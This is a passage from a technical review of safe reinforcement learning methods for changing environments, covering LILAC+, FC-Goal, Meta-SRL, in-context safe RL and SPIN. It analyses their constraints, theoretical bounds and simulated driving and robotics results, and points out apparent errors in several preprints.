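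Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* introduces LILAC+, a safety layer around an ordinary learning agent. A detector estimates the current context, and a predictor forecasts it over the next $H$ steps. In the driving experiments, the context consists of traffic density, how aggressively others drive, and sensor noise. LILAC+ builds three constraints from the forecast and allows an action only if the action satisfies all three. Otherwise, it substitutes a permitted action or a fallback action.

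*Context-based constraints* set thresholds for driving variables such as the gap to the car in front, the time to collision and the closing speed. The thresholds become stricter if the forecast is for denser traffic.

*Adaptation-speed constraints* tighten the thresholds further when the context seems likely to change faster than the agent can safely follow. LILAC+ computes the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{v_t^{req}}{v_t^{cap} + \epsilon}, \qquad v_t^{req} = \frac{1}{H}\,\Delta(\hat\kappa_{t+H}, \hat\kappa_t),$$

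where $\hat\kappa_t$ is the estimated context now, $\hat\kappa_{t+H}$ the forecast for $H$ steps ahead, $\Delta$ the distance between them, $v_t^{cap}$ the speed of change the agent can cope with, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the car expects friction to fall from 0.7 to 0.35 over ten steps, the required speed is 0.035 per step. If it can cope with 0.02 per step, the ratio is 1.75. Anything above 1 activates the constraint.

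LILAC+'s estimate of what the agent can cope with has a flaw, at least as the preprint describes it. The estimate is the largest recent change in context from which the safety layer recovered without its fallback. This is a distance, while the required speed is a distance per step. Unless the program also divides the estimate by $H$, a forecast change as large as the largest one the agent has handled gives a ratio of only 0.1 when $H$ is 10, and the constraint would stay off until the forecast change was ten times as large.

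*Soft-to-hard constraints* turn a limit on total cost into a limit on each step.

In his July preprint on adjustment speed, Tomashevskiy tested the second kind of constraint on its own. He avoided the mismatch by comparing two distances, the forecast change and the agent's capacity. He defined capacity as a high quantile of the forecast changes after which violations stayed below a tolerated rate for the next 1,000 steps. When a forecast change exceeds this capacity, the method penalises risky actions in training and makes the shield stricter.

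| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step window | 3,000–5,000 steps after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% | 8.40% | 6.98% |
| Training penalty only | 5.60% | 4.15% | 5.98% |
| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.35% | 3.08% |
| Both | 4.40% | 5.35% | 4.02% |

The figures are the share of steps with a violation, averaged over ten random seeds. Adding the penalty to the shield lowered violations in the first window but raised them in the other two. The difference in the first window is well within the confidence intervals. The preprint does not report rewards, so how much reward the agent gives up for the added safety is unknown. The capacity estimate is also doubtful. Each 1,000-step recovery period included about 500 further switches, so it can't show which changes the agent recovers from.

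### Dividing a safety budget

Suppose the agent may incur a total cost of $B_t$ over the remaining $N_t$ steps. LILAC+ limits the cost of the next step to

$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t D_t}, \qquad D_t = 1 + w_R R_t + w_\rho \max(0,\rho_t-1),$$

where $R_t$ is the predicted risk from traffic and sensor noise, and $w_R$ and $w_\rho$ are weights. (The published formula also adds a tiny number to $N_t$ to prevent division by zero.) A budget of 10 over 100 steps gives a limit of 0.1 per step. If the predicted risk adds 0.75 to the divisor, and a ratio of 1.75 adds another 0.75 (with $w_\rho = 1$), the divisor is 2.5 and the limit drops to 0.04.

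*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) analyses this conversion separately, in a shield called CPSS. According to its theorem, the total cost stays within the budget if every step's cost stays within its limit and the limits add up to no more than the budget.

The condition on the sum fails when the agent spends its budget cautiously. If it spends nothing, the limit rises from 0.1 at the first step to 10 at the last, and the 100 limits add up to about 52. The theorem doesn't need the condition, because the agent can spend at most $1/N_t$ of the remaining budget at each step, so the remainder never falls below zero. LILAC+ divides the limit by 2.5, which only lowers it, so the same argument applies.

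Two other conditions are harder to relax. First, the shield needs an accurate prediction of each action's cost under the current conditions before the agent takes it. Second, at least one action must always be within the limit. Once the agent has spent its budget, the limit is zero, and a car that is already too close to the one in front may have no zero-cost action.

The rule also lets unspent budget accumulate. If each violation has a cost of 1, a budget of 10 over 100 steps rules out every violation until fewer than ten steps remain, and then permits one at every step. The total cost stays within the budget, but the constraint is loosest at the end, when the road may be at its worst. The risk terms shorten this final period but don't remove it. With a divisor of 2.5, it lasts about four steps at first.

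In experiments on four simulated roads, CPSS reduced the average collision rate of a standard learning agent from 8.22% to 0.69%. The experiments compared CPSS only with the same agent unshielded, so they can't show whether an adaptive limit works better than a fixed one. On the merging road under the strongest changes, the rate fell only from 2.54% to 1.98%. The unshielded agent crashed less often there than in stationary traffic (10%), so stronger change did not reliably make the task harder.

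### LILAC+ in highway traffic

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on the same merging road and compared it with an unconstrained agent and one with fixed constraints. The results below are for the strongest changes, averaged over 30 runs from ten random seeds.

| Method | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 | 2,024 |
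| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 | 1,913 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the rest, but its reward was 8% lower than with fixed constraints and 38% lower than with no constraints. Tomashevskiy calls this reward "competitive", which is fair only in comparison with fixed constraints.

Stricter fixed constraints might also have reduced violations to 1.55 at the same reward, but the preprint doesn't include that comparison. The clearance figures are some evidence against this possibility, because LILAC+ kept less distance from other vehicles than the agent with fixed constraints and still had fewer violations, as one would expect if it was cautious mainly when caution was needed.

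A bigger problem is that the detector reads the current context from the simulator. The agent never has to work out from experience that traffic has become denser, so the test leaves out the delay and errors that make a change dangerous. The test shows what adaptive constraints can do when the agent already has the right context. On a real road the agent would have to infer the context, and one of the preprint's stated assumptions is that it does so accurately.

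The preprint also doesn't state the size of the safety budget or the length of the evaluation, so 1.55 violations can't be converted into a rate. It reports a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. If each run's result were a whole-number count, an average of 1.55 would require a standard deviation of at least about 0.5, so each result must be an average over an unstated number of episodes. The preprint compares the three constraint types only in a figure, where the full combination has the fewest violations.

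### From context to clearance in FC-Goal

Tomashevskiy's September preprint starts from a general goal, such as "avoid collisions", and learns what it requires in each context. FC-Goal (short for Future Constraint Goals) assumes that the context stays fixed within an episode, changes between episodes and follows some predictable pattern. Unlike LILAC+, it infers the context from the agent's own transitions. It works in five stages:

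1. **Context extraction.** As in the adjustment-speed method, an encoder turns a short window of transitions into a vector, here typically of 8 to 32 numbers. The window comes from the start of the episode, and training also rewards similar vectors from different parts of the same episode.
2. **Forecasting.** A second network takes the vectors from recent episodes and predicts those for at least the next ten. Each prediction is a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$.
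3. **Calibration.** Conformal prediction puts an ellipsoid around each forecast, large enough to contain the true context at a chosen rate $1-\alpha$.
4. **Clearance prediction.** A third network predicts a low quantile of the car's future clearance.
5. **Filtering.** A planner in the style of MPC keeps only action sequences with enough predicted clearance for every context in the ellipsoid.

The ellipsoid comes from the score

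$$s = (\hat z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\hat z-\mu),$$

where $\hat z$ is the context that the first network extracts once the episode begins. The score measures each error relative to its expected size. An error of 0.2 adds 4 to the score if the forecast's standard deviation was 0.1, but only 1 if it was 0.2. If 95% of recent scores were below 6, the ellipsoid includes every context that scores at most 6. It then extends about 2.4 standard deviations from the forecast in each direction.

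The published loss for the forecasting network contains only the squared errors of the means, so as printed it doesn't train the network to estimate how uncertain each forecast is. Calibration corrects the overall size of the ellipsoid but not its shape. It also uses only errors for the next episode, so the ellipsoids for later episodes may be too small.

Clearance is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance $d_0 + hv$, which grows with the car's speed $v$. With $d_0 = 5$ metres and $h = 1$ second, the safe distance at 15 m/s is 20 metres. If the nearest vehicle is 27 metres away, the clearance is 7 metres. A violation occurs when clearance falls to zero, before the cars touch.

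The clearance network learns a low quantile by training with unequal penalties. For the 5% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each metre of clearance it overestimates and 0.05 for each metre it underestimates. The average penalty is lowest when the real clearance falls below the prediction 5% of the time.

At each step, the filter draws candidate sequences of steering, throttle and brake commands and simulates the car's own movement under each. A sequence passes if the predicted quantile is at least a margin $\epsilon$ at every step, for every context in the ellipsoid. Checking every context exactly would be too slow, so the filter tests a few points on the ellipsoid's surface and may miss a context where the quantile is lower. The filter then executes the first action of the passing sequence with the best progress and smoothness. If no sequence passes, the car brakes in its lane, a fallback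 that CASRL lacks.

### How the safety bound weakens with the horizon

FC-Goal's main theorem covers the next $n$ steps and makes three assumptions. The first is that the true context lies in the ellipsoid with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The second is that, for every context in the ellipsoid, the real clearance at each step falls below the predicted quantile with probability at most $q$. The third is that the filter has found a plan whose predicted quantile is at least $\epsilon$ at every step.

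If the true context is in the ellipsoid, the plan's predicted clearance is sufficient for that context too. The real clearance can then fall below $\epsilon$ only at a step where it falls below the predicted quantile. There are $n$ such steps, and the probability that at least one goes wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, $nq$. (This is the *union bound*.) Adding the chance that the context lies outside the ellipsoid gives

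$$P(\text{clearance at least } \epsilon \text{ at all } n \text{ steps}) \ge 1-\alpha-nq.$$

With $n = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the guarantee is 0.85 for $q = 0.01$ and 0.45 for $q = 0.05$. At $q = 0.1$ it is below zero and therefore useless. A guarantee of 0.95 with $\alpha = 0.025$ would require $q = 0.0025$. The network would then have to be accurate for the worst one in 400 outcomes, for which it has little data.

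For a longer run of $T$ steps, Tomashevskiy divides time into blocks of $n$ steps and adds up their failure probabilities, which bounds the total failure probability by $\lceil T/n\rceil(\alpha+nq)$. At $q = 0.01$, each block adds 0.15, so after seven blocks, or 70 steps, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer provides any information.

Within one episode, this calculation is more pessimistic than necessary because it counts the risk of a wrong context again in every block, although the context stays the same. The filter also replans at every step, so the car executes only the first action of each plan. Each executed step therefore fails with probability at most $q$ when the context is in the ellipsoid, and the total for the episode is at most $\alpha + Tq$. With $q = 0.001$ and 100 steps, this bound is 0.15, compared with 0.60 from the blocks. This argument also avoids a weakness in the published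 proof, which treats the car as carrying out the whole plan it checked at the start.

The union bound is wasteful because errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls using it to extend conformal prediction over a whole trajectory "naive". Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the union bound by combining the errors at several steps into one score and calibrating that score directly. They use additional data to choose each step's weight. Replanning helps too. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) combined conformal regions with MPC and found that plans made once at the start are overly cautious, because predictions of the distant future are inaccurate and have large error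 regions.

A tighter formula would still depend on the theorem's assumptions. Training with unequal penalties makes the quantile right on average over the training data, but the theorem requires it to be right in the car's particular situation. The filter makes this requirement harder to meet because, like CASRL's planner, it tends to select plans that the model rates too highly. Coverage of the context is also uncertain, because errors in forecasting a series of changing contexts generally aren't exchangeable. FC-Goal recalibrates on recent episodes, which helps with slow drift but doesn't guarantee coverage after a sudden change. The theorem doesn't cover steps at which the car falls back on braking.

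The filter in the main text also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem uses the current episode's ellipsoid at all $n$ steps, which is correct because the context is fixed until the episode ends. The filter's published formula instead pairs the clearance $k$ steps ahead with the context $k$ *episodes* ahead, so, taken literally, it would check a car's clearance three steps ahead against the traffic expected three drives later.

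### FC-Goal's collision rates

Tomashevskiy tested FC-Goal with two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, using three random seeds. He varied the *context persistence*, the probability that the next episode has the same context as the current one. As persistence fell from 1 to 0.50, collision rates on the merging road without the safety layer rose from about 5.5% to 19.1% for DQN and 16.6% for PPO. With the safety layer, collision rates stayed below 1% in every setting, 92% to 99% lower than without it. He also tested the method with parts removed, at a persistence of 0.70.

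| Version | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint based on context alone | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| Forecast without conformal calibration | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Using the context reduced collisions by more than half compared with the fixed constraint. Adding the forecast helped only a little, while calibration reduced the rate about tenfold. Calibration makes the filter allow for a wider range of contexts, but a larger fixed safety margin probably would not have had the same effect, because a larger margin should keep the car farther from others, and the full method kept the least distance.

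The summary of results by road has an apparent labelling error. The ten detailed results for the merging road average 11.76% without the safety layer and 0.34% with it, but the summary lists these figures for the highway and gives 14.76% and 1.88% for the merging road. The two rows may simply be swapped, in which case the safety layer reduced collisions by 97.1% on the merging road and 87.2% on the highway. Alternatively, the detailed results may come from the highway. The table above would then also be for the highway, because its first and last rows match those results. The safety layer greatly reduced collisions on both roads, so the discrepancy mainly affects which road each result describes.

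The preprint doesn't define whether the collision rate counts steps or episodes. By default, a drive on the merging road lasts about 12 decisions at 30 m/s. If the rate is per step, 0.21% means that about one drive in 40 ends in a crash.

Reward is a poor measure of performance on this road because a slower car can earn more. In the Farama Foundation's source code for the simulator, highway-env, each decision earns a reward between 0 and 1 by default, and the drive ends when the car has passed the ramp or crashed. A car at 30 m/s earns at most about 12 in total, while one that keeps to 20 m/s in the right-hand lane needs 17 decisions and earns about 15. If FC-Goal's experiments kept these settings, the slightly higher reward with the safety layer could simply mean that the car drove more slowly.

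The simulator has another known problem, which the Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* explains. In the versions of the merging, intersection and racetrack roads that these preprints used, the search for the nearest car ahead or behind covers only the current segment of road. Simulated drivers rely on this search when they change lanes, so near a segment boundary they can miss a car just across it. One such boundary is where the ramp meets the highway on the merging road. The flaw affects runs with and without the safety layer, so it probably doesn't explain the large differences between them, but it could distort the collision rates. The Farama Foundation's *Merge* recommends a corrected version of the merging road for new experiments.

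### Forecasting random changes

An agent can forecast little in these experiments, because FC-Goal's contexts change at random between episodes and the preprint describes no pattern in their order. At a persistence of 0.70, the best guess is usually that the next episode's context will be the same, and a context has less than a 3% chance of lasting another ten episodes. The network can learn how often contexts change but can't anticipate a particular change. This may be why the forecast reduced collisions only from 2.74% to 2.03%. With three seeds per algorithm, that difference could also be due to chance.

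The context also stays constant during a drive, and FC-Goal extracts it at the start. A forecast would therefore be most useful in the first few steps, before the agent has enough transitions to identify the context. But the published algorithm collects those transitions before it starts the filter, with no specified method for keeping the car safe until then.

LILAC+ has a related problem. Its predictor counts past changes of context and forecasts the most likely sequence, with a built-in bias toward no change. Whenever staying in the current context is most likely at each step, the forecast is constant, so the required speed of adaptation is zero and the adaptation-speed constraint stays off. A 20% chance of a dangerous change at the next step would not activate it. A predictor that kept the whole probability distribution, as FC-Goal's ellipsoids are meant to, could account for such a risk.

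A better test would use changes that are preceded by some warning signs, such as traffic that builds up towards rush hour, and compare the forecast with the assumption that current conditions will continue. It would also need to report how accurate the forecasts were, how often the ellipsoid contained the true context and how often the filter intervened. FC-Goal's preprint gives none of these figures, and Tomashevskiy lists them as future work.

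## Learning across a sequence of related tasks

Forecasting helps only if changes follow a pattern. An agent that can't predict the next condition may still be able to prepare for it through *meta-learning*, which means training on many related tasks so that adapting to a new one takes little data. Each new condition then counts as a new task with its own CMDP. Tomashevskiy's survey similarly defines non-stationarity as a change in at least one part of the MDP from one task to the next. Meta-learning's value for safety depends on whether, and how soon, experience with earlier tasks reduces violations in the next one.

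*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding et al., 2024) presents the first proved bounds for this setting. In its method, Meta-SRL, an inner algorithm learns each task as it arrives. Between tasks, an outer algorithm chooses the inner algorithm's starting policy and learning rate for the next task.

### What a good starting policy is worth

The inner algorithm is CRPO, an existing method for a single CMDP. At each of $M$ steps, it checks whether the current policy's expected costs are within their limits, allowing a small tolerance. If they are, it adjusts the policy to earn more reward; otherwise, it adjusts the policy to reduce one of the costs that are too high.

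With accurate value estimates, the reward lost and the expected cost above the limit are both at most

$$\frac{2K}{\alpha M} + \alpha C, \qquad K = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^*}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)\big], \qquad C = \frac{4c_{\max}^2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $c_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost per step, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $K$ measures how far the starting policy $\pi_0$ is from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. With the best learning rate, the bound is $2\sqrt{2KC/M}$.

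Suppose there are four actions, and one is best in each state. A starting policy that chooses at random has $K = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. One that picks the best action 90% of the time has $K = 0.105$, so it reaches the same bound in about a thirteenth of the steps. If the starting policy never picks the best action, $K$ is infinite, so Khattar and colleagues require it to give every action some minimum probability in every state. That includes dangerous actions, because an action that was dangerous in all earlier tasks might be the best in the next.

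The bound is too loose to certify a real agent. On a grid of 16 squares with four actions, costs of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted cost can't exceed 10, so the bound is informative only below 10. To reach that point, CRPO would need about 28,000 steps from a random policy and over 2,000 from the better starting policy. The agent had only eight steps in the experiments on such a grid.

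### How similar the tasks must be

The ideal starting policy would be close to the optimal policies of all the tasks. Khattar and colleagues measure how close a single policy can get by

$$D^2 = \min_{\phi}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t^*\,\|\,\phi)\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks. Despite its name, "task-similarity", $D$ is zero for identical tasks and grows as they differ. It compares best policies, not physics, so two roads with very different friction count as identical if the same driving is best on both.

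The outer algorithm uses the policies CRPO found, because the optimal ones are unknown, and estimates from recorded data how often each policy visits each state. After every task, it moves the starting policy a little closer to the one CRPO just found. On a small grid, this amounts to averaging the past policies in each state, with more weight for those that visited that state often. If one policy spends 9% of its time in a state and brakes there with probability 0.9, and another spends 1% and brakes with probability 0.1, the new starting policy brakes there with probability 0.82, rather than the 0.5 a plain average would give.

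Averaged over tasks, the reward loss and the violation are then both at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T^{-1/2} + \bar e + \hat D^2}{M}},$$

where $\bar e$ is the average estimation error per task and $\hat D$ is $D$ computed from the policies CRPO found. More tasks shrink the first term. The second shrinks only if the estimates improve, for example through longer training on each task. The third is a floor that experience can't lower.

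A simple version of the braking car example shows how much the floor matters. Suppose that at some distance from an obstacle the car can either brake or keep going, and that braking is right on wet roads and wrong on dry ones. If half of all drives are wet, the best single starting policy brakes half the time. Its $D^2$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the same as that of a policy that has learned nothing. If only 10% of drives are wet, $D^2$ falls to 0.33 and the bound falls by about a third. A method that identified the road surface could do well in both cases, but a shared starting policy helps only when most tasks require the same behaviour.

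Khattar and colleagues also analyse a version in which the best starting policy changes over time and the learning rate adapts from task to task. Its published bound shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate, even if the tasks have nothing in common. That can't be right, because if a coin toss decides between wet and dry before each drive, past drives don't help predict the next toss. The cause appears to be a mistake in the appendix, where a learning-rate term that should appear once per task appears only once in total. With the missing terms restored, the bound levels off at a value that depends on how much the tasks differ.

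### Violations that the average leaves out

The violation bound covers only the policy that CRPO returns after $M$ steps. The policies it tries during those steps can exceed the limit on a cost, and CRPO starts reducing that cost only after the current policy has exceeded the limit. An agent could therefore meet the bound in every task and still have accidents at the start of each one.

Averaging over tasks also hides differences between them. As the average is defined, a task that stays well under its limit can offset one that exceeds it. The proof gives a stronger guarantee that doesn't allow this offsetting, because it bounds the excess in each task before averaging, and those bounds are never negative. But an average excess of 0.1 over 100 tasks would still allow one task to exceed its limit by 10.

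The experiments compared Meta-SRL with other ways of choosing a starting policy, on both similar and dissimilar tasks. The main settings were as follows.

| Environment | Tasks | Similar tasks | Dissimilar tasks | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, a 4×4 grid | 10 | one square differs from the first grid | each square frozen with probability 0.3–0.7 | falling into a hole |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum | 50 | noise of variance 0.1 in masses and balance | variance 0.3 | a link swinging in a forbidden direction |
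| Half-Cheetah, a running robot | 100 | target speed 0.35–0.65 m/s | 0–1 m/s | head too far from a set height |

Agents trained on the final task for eight steps of five episodes each in Frozen Lake and for five steps in Acrobot. Khattar and colleagues ran each method ten times and plotted the results as curves. When tasks were dissimilar, Meta-SRL reached high reward and low constraint violation sooner than the alternatives. Starting from a policy trained on one other task also gave high reward in Acrobot and Half-Cheetah but broke the constraints. When tasks were similar, this approach did about as well as Meta-SRL.

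In Half-Cheetah, the tasks differ in target speed, while the safety requirement concerns the robot's head. The robot could therefore carry a safe posture over from one task to the next. The holes in Frozen Lake move between tasks, so that experiment better tests whether experience prevents accidents when the dangers change. Unlike CASRL, none of the alternatives inferred the current conditions from experience.

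### Safety from the first step

Yuan, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *All-Time Safety and Sample-Efficient Meta Update for Online Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning*, aim to keep a robot safe both during and after learning. Their method masks the learned policy, which reduces the probability of unsafe actions to a "sufficiently small value". This standard applies to each action, so a low average cost at the end of training isn't enough to meet it. Some risk can still remain. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one in 1,000 independent steps is 63%. Reducing that to 1% would require a chance of about 0.001% per step.

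Before the agent has any data from a new task, it depends on the mask and the starting parameters. The mask can work from the first step only if some knowledge of which actions are unsafe in the new task is already available from another source, such as a map or a model of the robot. As with CASRL's check against its prior model, the mask protects the agent only as far as that knowledge is correct.

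The starting parameters come from the previous task. Yuan and colleagues assume a *Markov task transition*, in which the next task depends only on the current one. They treat choosing the starting parameters as a second reinforcement-learning problem, where the current task is the state and the parameters for the next task are the action. Each task provides only one transition for this second problem, so they use an off-policy algorithm, which can reuse old data.

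This can improve on a single starting policy. Suppose half of all drives are wet, but the weather stays the same from one drive to the next 90% of the time. The best single policy for the braking car still has a $D^2$ of 0.69. A starting policy that depends on the last drive lowers the average distance to 0.33, which reduces Khattar and colleagues' bound by about a third. But on the 10% of drives when the weather changes, the agent starts with a policy suited to the wrong conditions, and its safety depends on the mask.

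Yuan and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, Acrobot, Half-Cheetah and Hopper, a one-legged robot. They compared it with Meta-SRL and with variants of FTML, which fits a starting point to all past tasks, and SAILR, which overrides risky actions during learning.

Another way to protect the first steps is to start with a policy that is safe in every task. In *Safe meta-RL*, Xu and Zhu (2025) train a starting policy whose costs stay within the limits, plus a chosen allowance, across all tasks in the distribution. The agent then adapts this policy with a formula that makes actions more likely if their expected reward is higher and less likely if their expected cost is higher. Each adapted policy also meets the limits, a property they call *anytime safety*. The formula needs estimates of reward and cost in the new task, so the agent has to rely on the starting policy until it has them.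 The braking car would therefore start every drive with a policy cautious enough for ice.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) adds a bound on how much data the agent needs. Its theorem assumes Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin $\xi$ to spare. With high probability, the agent then explores the new task without breaking the constraints and ends with a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. According to the paper's slides, the number of samples it needs grows with $\xi^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ and with a measure of how varied the tasks are. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ factor by 100,000. However, if the set of tasks is small, or the distribution is concentrated on a few of them, the agent can need far fewer samples than it would learning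 from scratch.

Earlier methods tried to make the first steps safer without such a guarantee. PEARL starts a new task with no experience of it. Wen and colleagues' 2022 extension, PEARL+, also trains the policy to perform well before it has adapted. *MESA* learns a measure of risk from recorded data and roughly halved violations in simulated environments with unfamiliar dynamics. It also needs some recorded data from the new environment, so it can't help with conditions that nobody has encountered before.

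*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* treats the agent's belief about the task as part of the state, so its safety check accounts for uncertainty from the first step. The exact analysis uses the correct belief, but the practical method uses a learned approximation of it.

### Adapting without changing the weights

Retraining a policy on a new task takes time and computing power. *In-context reinforcement learning* avoids retraining by giving a neural network, usually a transformer, the history of its own actions, rewards and costs as input, often over many episodes. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so any improvement comes from the growing history. CASRL's disturbance model also adapts without retraining, but CASRL uses a separate planner to choose actions, while in-context reinforcement learning uses the same network to interpret the history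 and choose actions.

Researchers have tested cost limits in this setting since 2025. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, require the expected cost of every test episode to stay within a budget, including the first. Their method, SCARED, trains a network on many tasks and gives it the remaining budget as an input. During training, it penalises only episodes whose cost exceeds the budget:

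$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}_k] - \lambda\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}_k] - \delta\big).$$

With a budget $\delta$ of 10, two episodes with expected costs of 14 and 6 incur a penalty of $4\lambda$. If the formula added up the differences between expected cost and budget, the second episode would cancel out the first and there would be no penalty. After each update, $\lambda$ changes in proportion to the excess in the worst episode.

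Moeini and colleagues prove that if this procedure settles at a fixed point, the policy there is optimal and within budget. The proof assumes that a suitable policy exists and that the constrained problem has a well-behaved dual form. It doesn't show that training reaches a fixed point or, more importantly for changing conditions, that a network trained on one set of tasks will stay within budget on another.

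The experiments test that claim. In one, the agent moves on a 9×9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles and a hidden goal, and sees only its own position. Training tasks place goals and obstacles mostly near the centre, and test tasks place them near the edge. Similar tests used two simulated robots. In other tests, two running robots had to obey speed limits that had not appeared in training. Over successive episodes, SCARED earned more reward and incurred less cost, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. A larger budget led to higher returns.

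Xu and Zhu's SafeMeta earned good returns on the running robots but didn't reduce its violations as it adapted, even though it could change its weights. Its behaviour also didn't vary with the budget. Moeini and colleagues attribute this to SafeMeta not keeping a history across episodes. The result doesn't contradict the anytime guarantee, which holds only if the starting policy is safe in every task.

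### How often agents exceed the budget

As with CMDPs, an average cost can hide many violations. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also counted the episodes that went over budget. They studied Safe AD, which trains a transformer to imitate recorded histories of an agent learning new tasks. The teacher that produces these histories searches for the goal or the speed limit, then switches to an expert policy. It searches more cautiously when less budget remains. On the grid, varying the teacher's budget from one history to the next lowered Safe AD's violation rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with a fixed budget.

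They also added a correction during use, called A-Lag. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action. The agent multiplies each action's probability by $e^{-\lambda\hat c}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, a $\lambda$ of 2 cuts the probability of the costly one from 50% to 12%. After each episode, $\lambda$ rises if the episode's cost was over budget and falls if it was under.

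The table shows the share of episodes over budget in four of the five environments. CDT is an existing transformer that also receives reward and cost targets but isn't designed to learn new tasks from repeated episodes.

| Environment | CDT | Safe AD | A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, hidden goal | 19.5% | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car robot, hidden goal | 27.0% | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Half-Cheetah, hidden speed limit | 23.9% | 12.3% | 15.8% |
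| Ant, hidden speed limit | 36.4% | 35.6% | 18.4% |

A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments, including Half-Cheetah, where it exceeded the budget more often. In Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget half as often as Safe AD, but by about 12 each time instead of 6, so the average excess was the same. It also earned 18% less reward in Ant. Kwon and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within budget. They didn't run SCARED on these tests, so its violation rate on them is unknown.

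In every environment, A-Lag's violations were most frequent in the first episode and then dropped. This is expected, because $\lambda$ starts at zero and the history is empty. The correction also responds only after an episode ends, so it can't prevent the first accident in a new task.

In both sets of experiments, the task stays the same while the agent builds up its history. Kwon and colleagues clear the history before each new deployment, but in practice there may be no signal to clear it, as with CASRL's record of transitions. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that the agent must also judge which evidence to keep, because old evidence can become useful again if earlier conditions return. They argue that success on unfamiliar tasks doesn't show that an agent can recover from a change, and propose tests with deliberately outdated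 histories. A safety version of such a test would record twenty dry drives in a car's history, start the rain without resetting that history, and count the violations before the car's driving changes.

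## Testing a new policy against forecast performance before using it

Agents that adapt as they act try out each change on the real system. A more cautious operator can keep a trusted policy running and replace it only when past data suggest that a new one will do at least as well. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) extends this approach, called *safe policy improvement*, to environments that change between episodes. Its algorithm, SPIN, forecasts each policy's expected total reward without inferring the context or forecasting it, as FC-Goal does.

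Let $\rho(\pi, i)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in episode $i$. After $k$ episodes, SPIN picks a policy $\pi_{new}$ to run, and the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{new}, k+\delta) \ge \rho(\pi_{safe}, k+\delta)\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\pi_{safe}$ is the trusted policy, $\delta$ is how many episodes ahead the forecast looks, and $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of error. SPIN may pick the trusted policy itself, so an algorithm that never changed anything would meet the requirement.

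"Safe" means something different here than in a CMDP, because there is no separate safety cost or limit on harm. Enough extra reward can therefore make up for more crashes. The standard is also lower when the trusted policy is worse. If the trusted policy crashes at every emergency stop on a wet road, a candidate that crashes at nine stops in ten counts as an improvement. The requirement makes most sense where the existing system is acceptable and the reward covers the harms that matter, as might be the case with a doctor's insulin prescription.

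### From old data to a forecast

SPIN first estimates how a candidate policy would have done in each past episode, although a different policy was in control. It uses *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the candidate would have chosen more often:

$$\hat\rho(\pi,i) = \sum_t \left(\prod_{l=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_l \mid s_l)}{\beta_i(a_l \mid s_l)}\right)\gamma^t r_t.$$

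Here $\beta_i$ is the policy that acted in episode $i$. Suppose it braked with probability 0.5 in some state, and the candidate would brake with probability 0.8. The rewards from then on are multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if the car braked and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it didn't. The estimate is right on average as long as the old policy gave every action some minimum probability, which again includes dangerous actions.

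Each episode's weight is the product of the weights for its individual decisions, which makes the estimates noisy. After ten decisions, episode weights can range from about 0.0001 to 110, so a few episodes can dominate the result.

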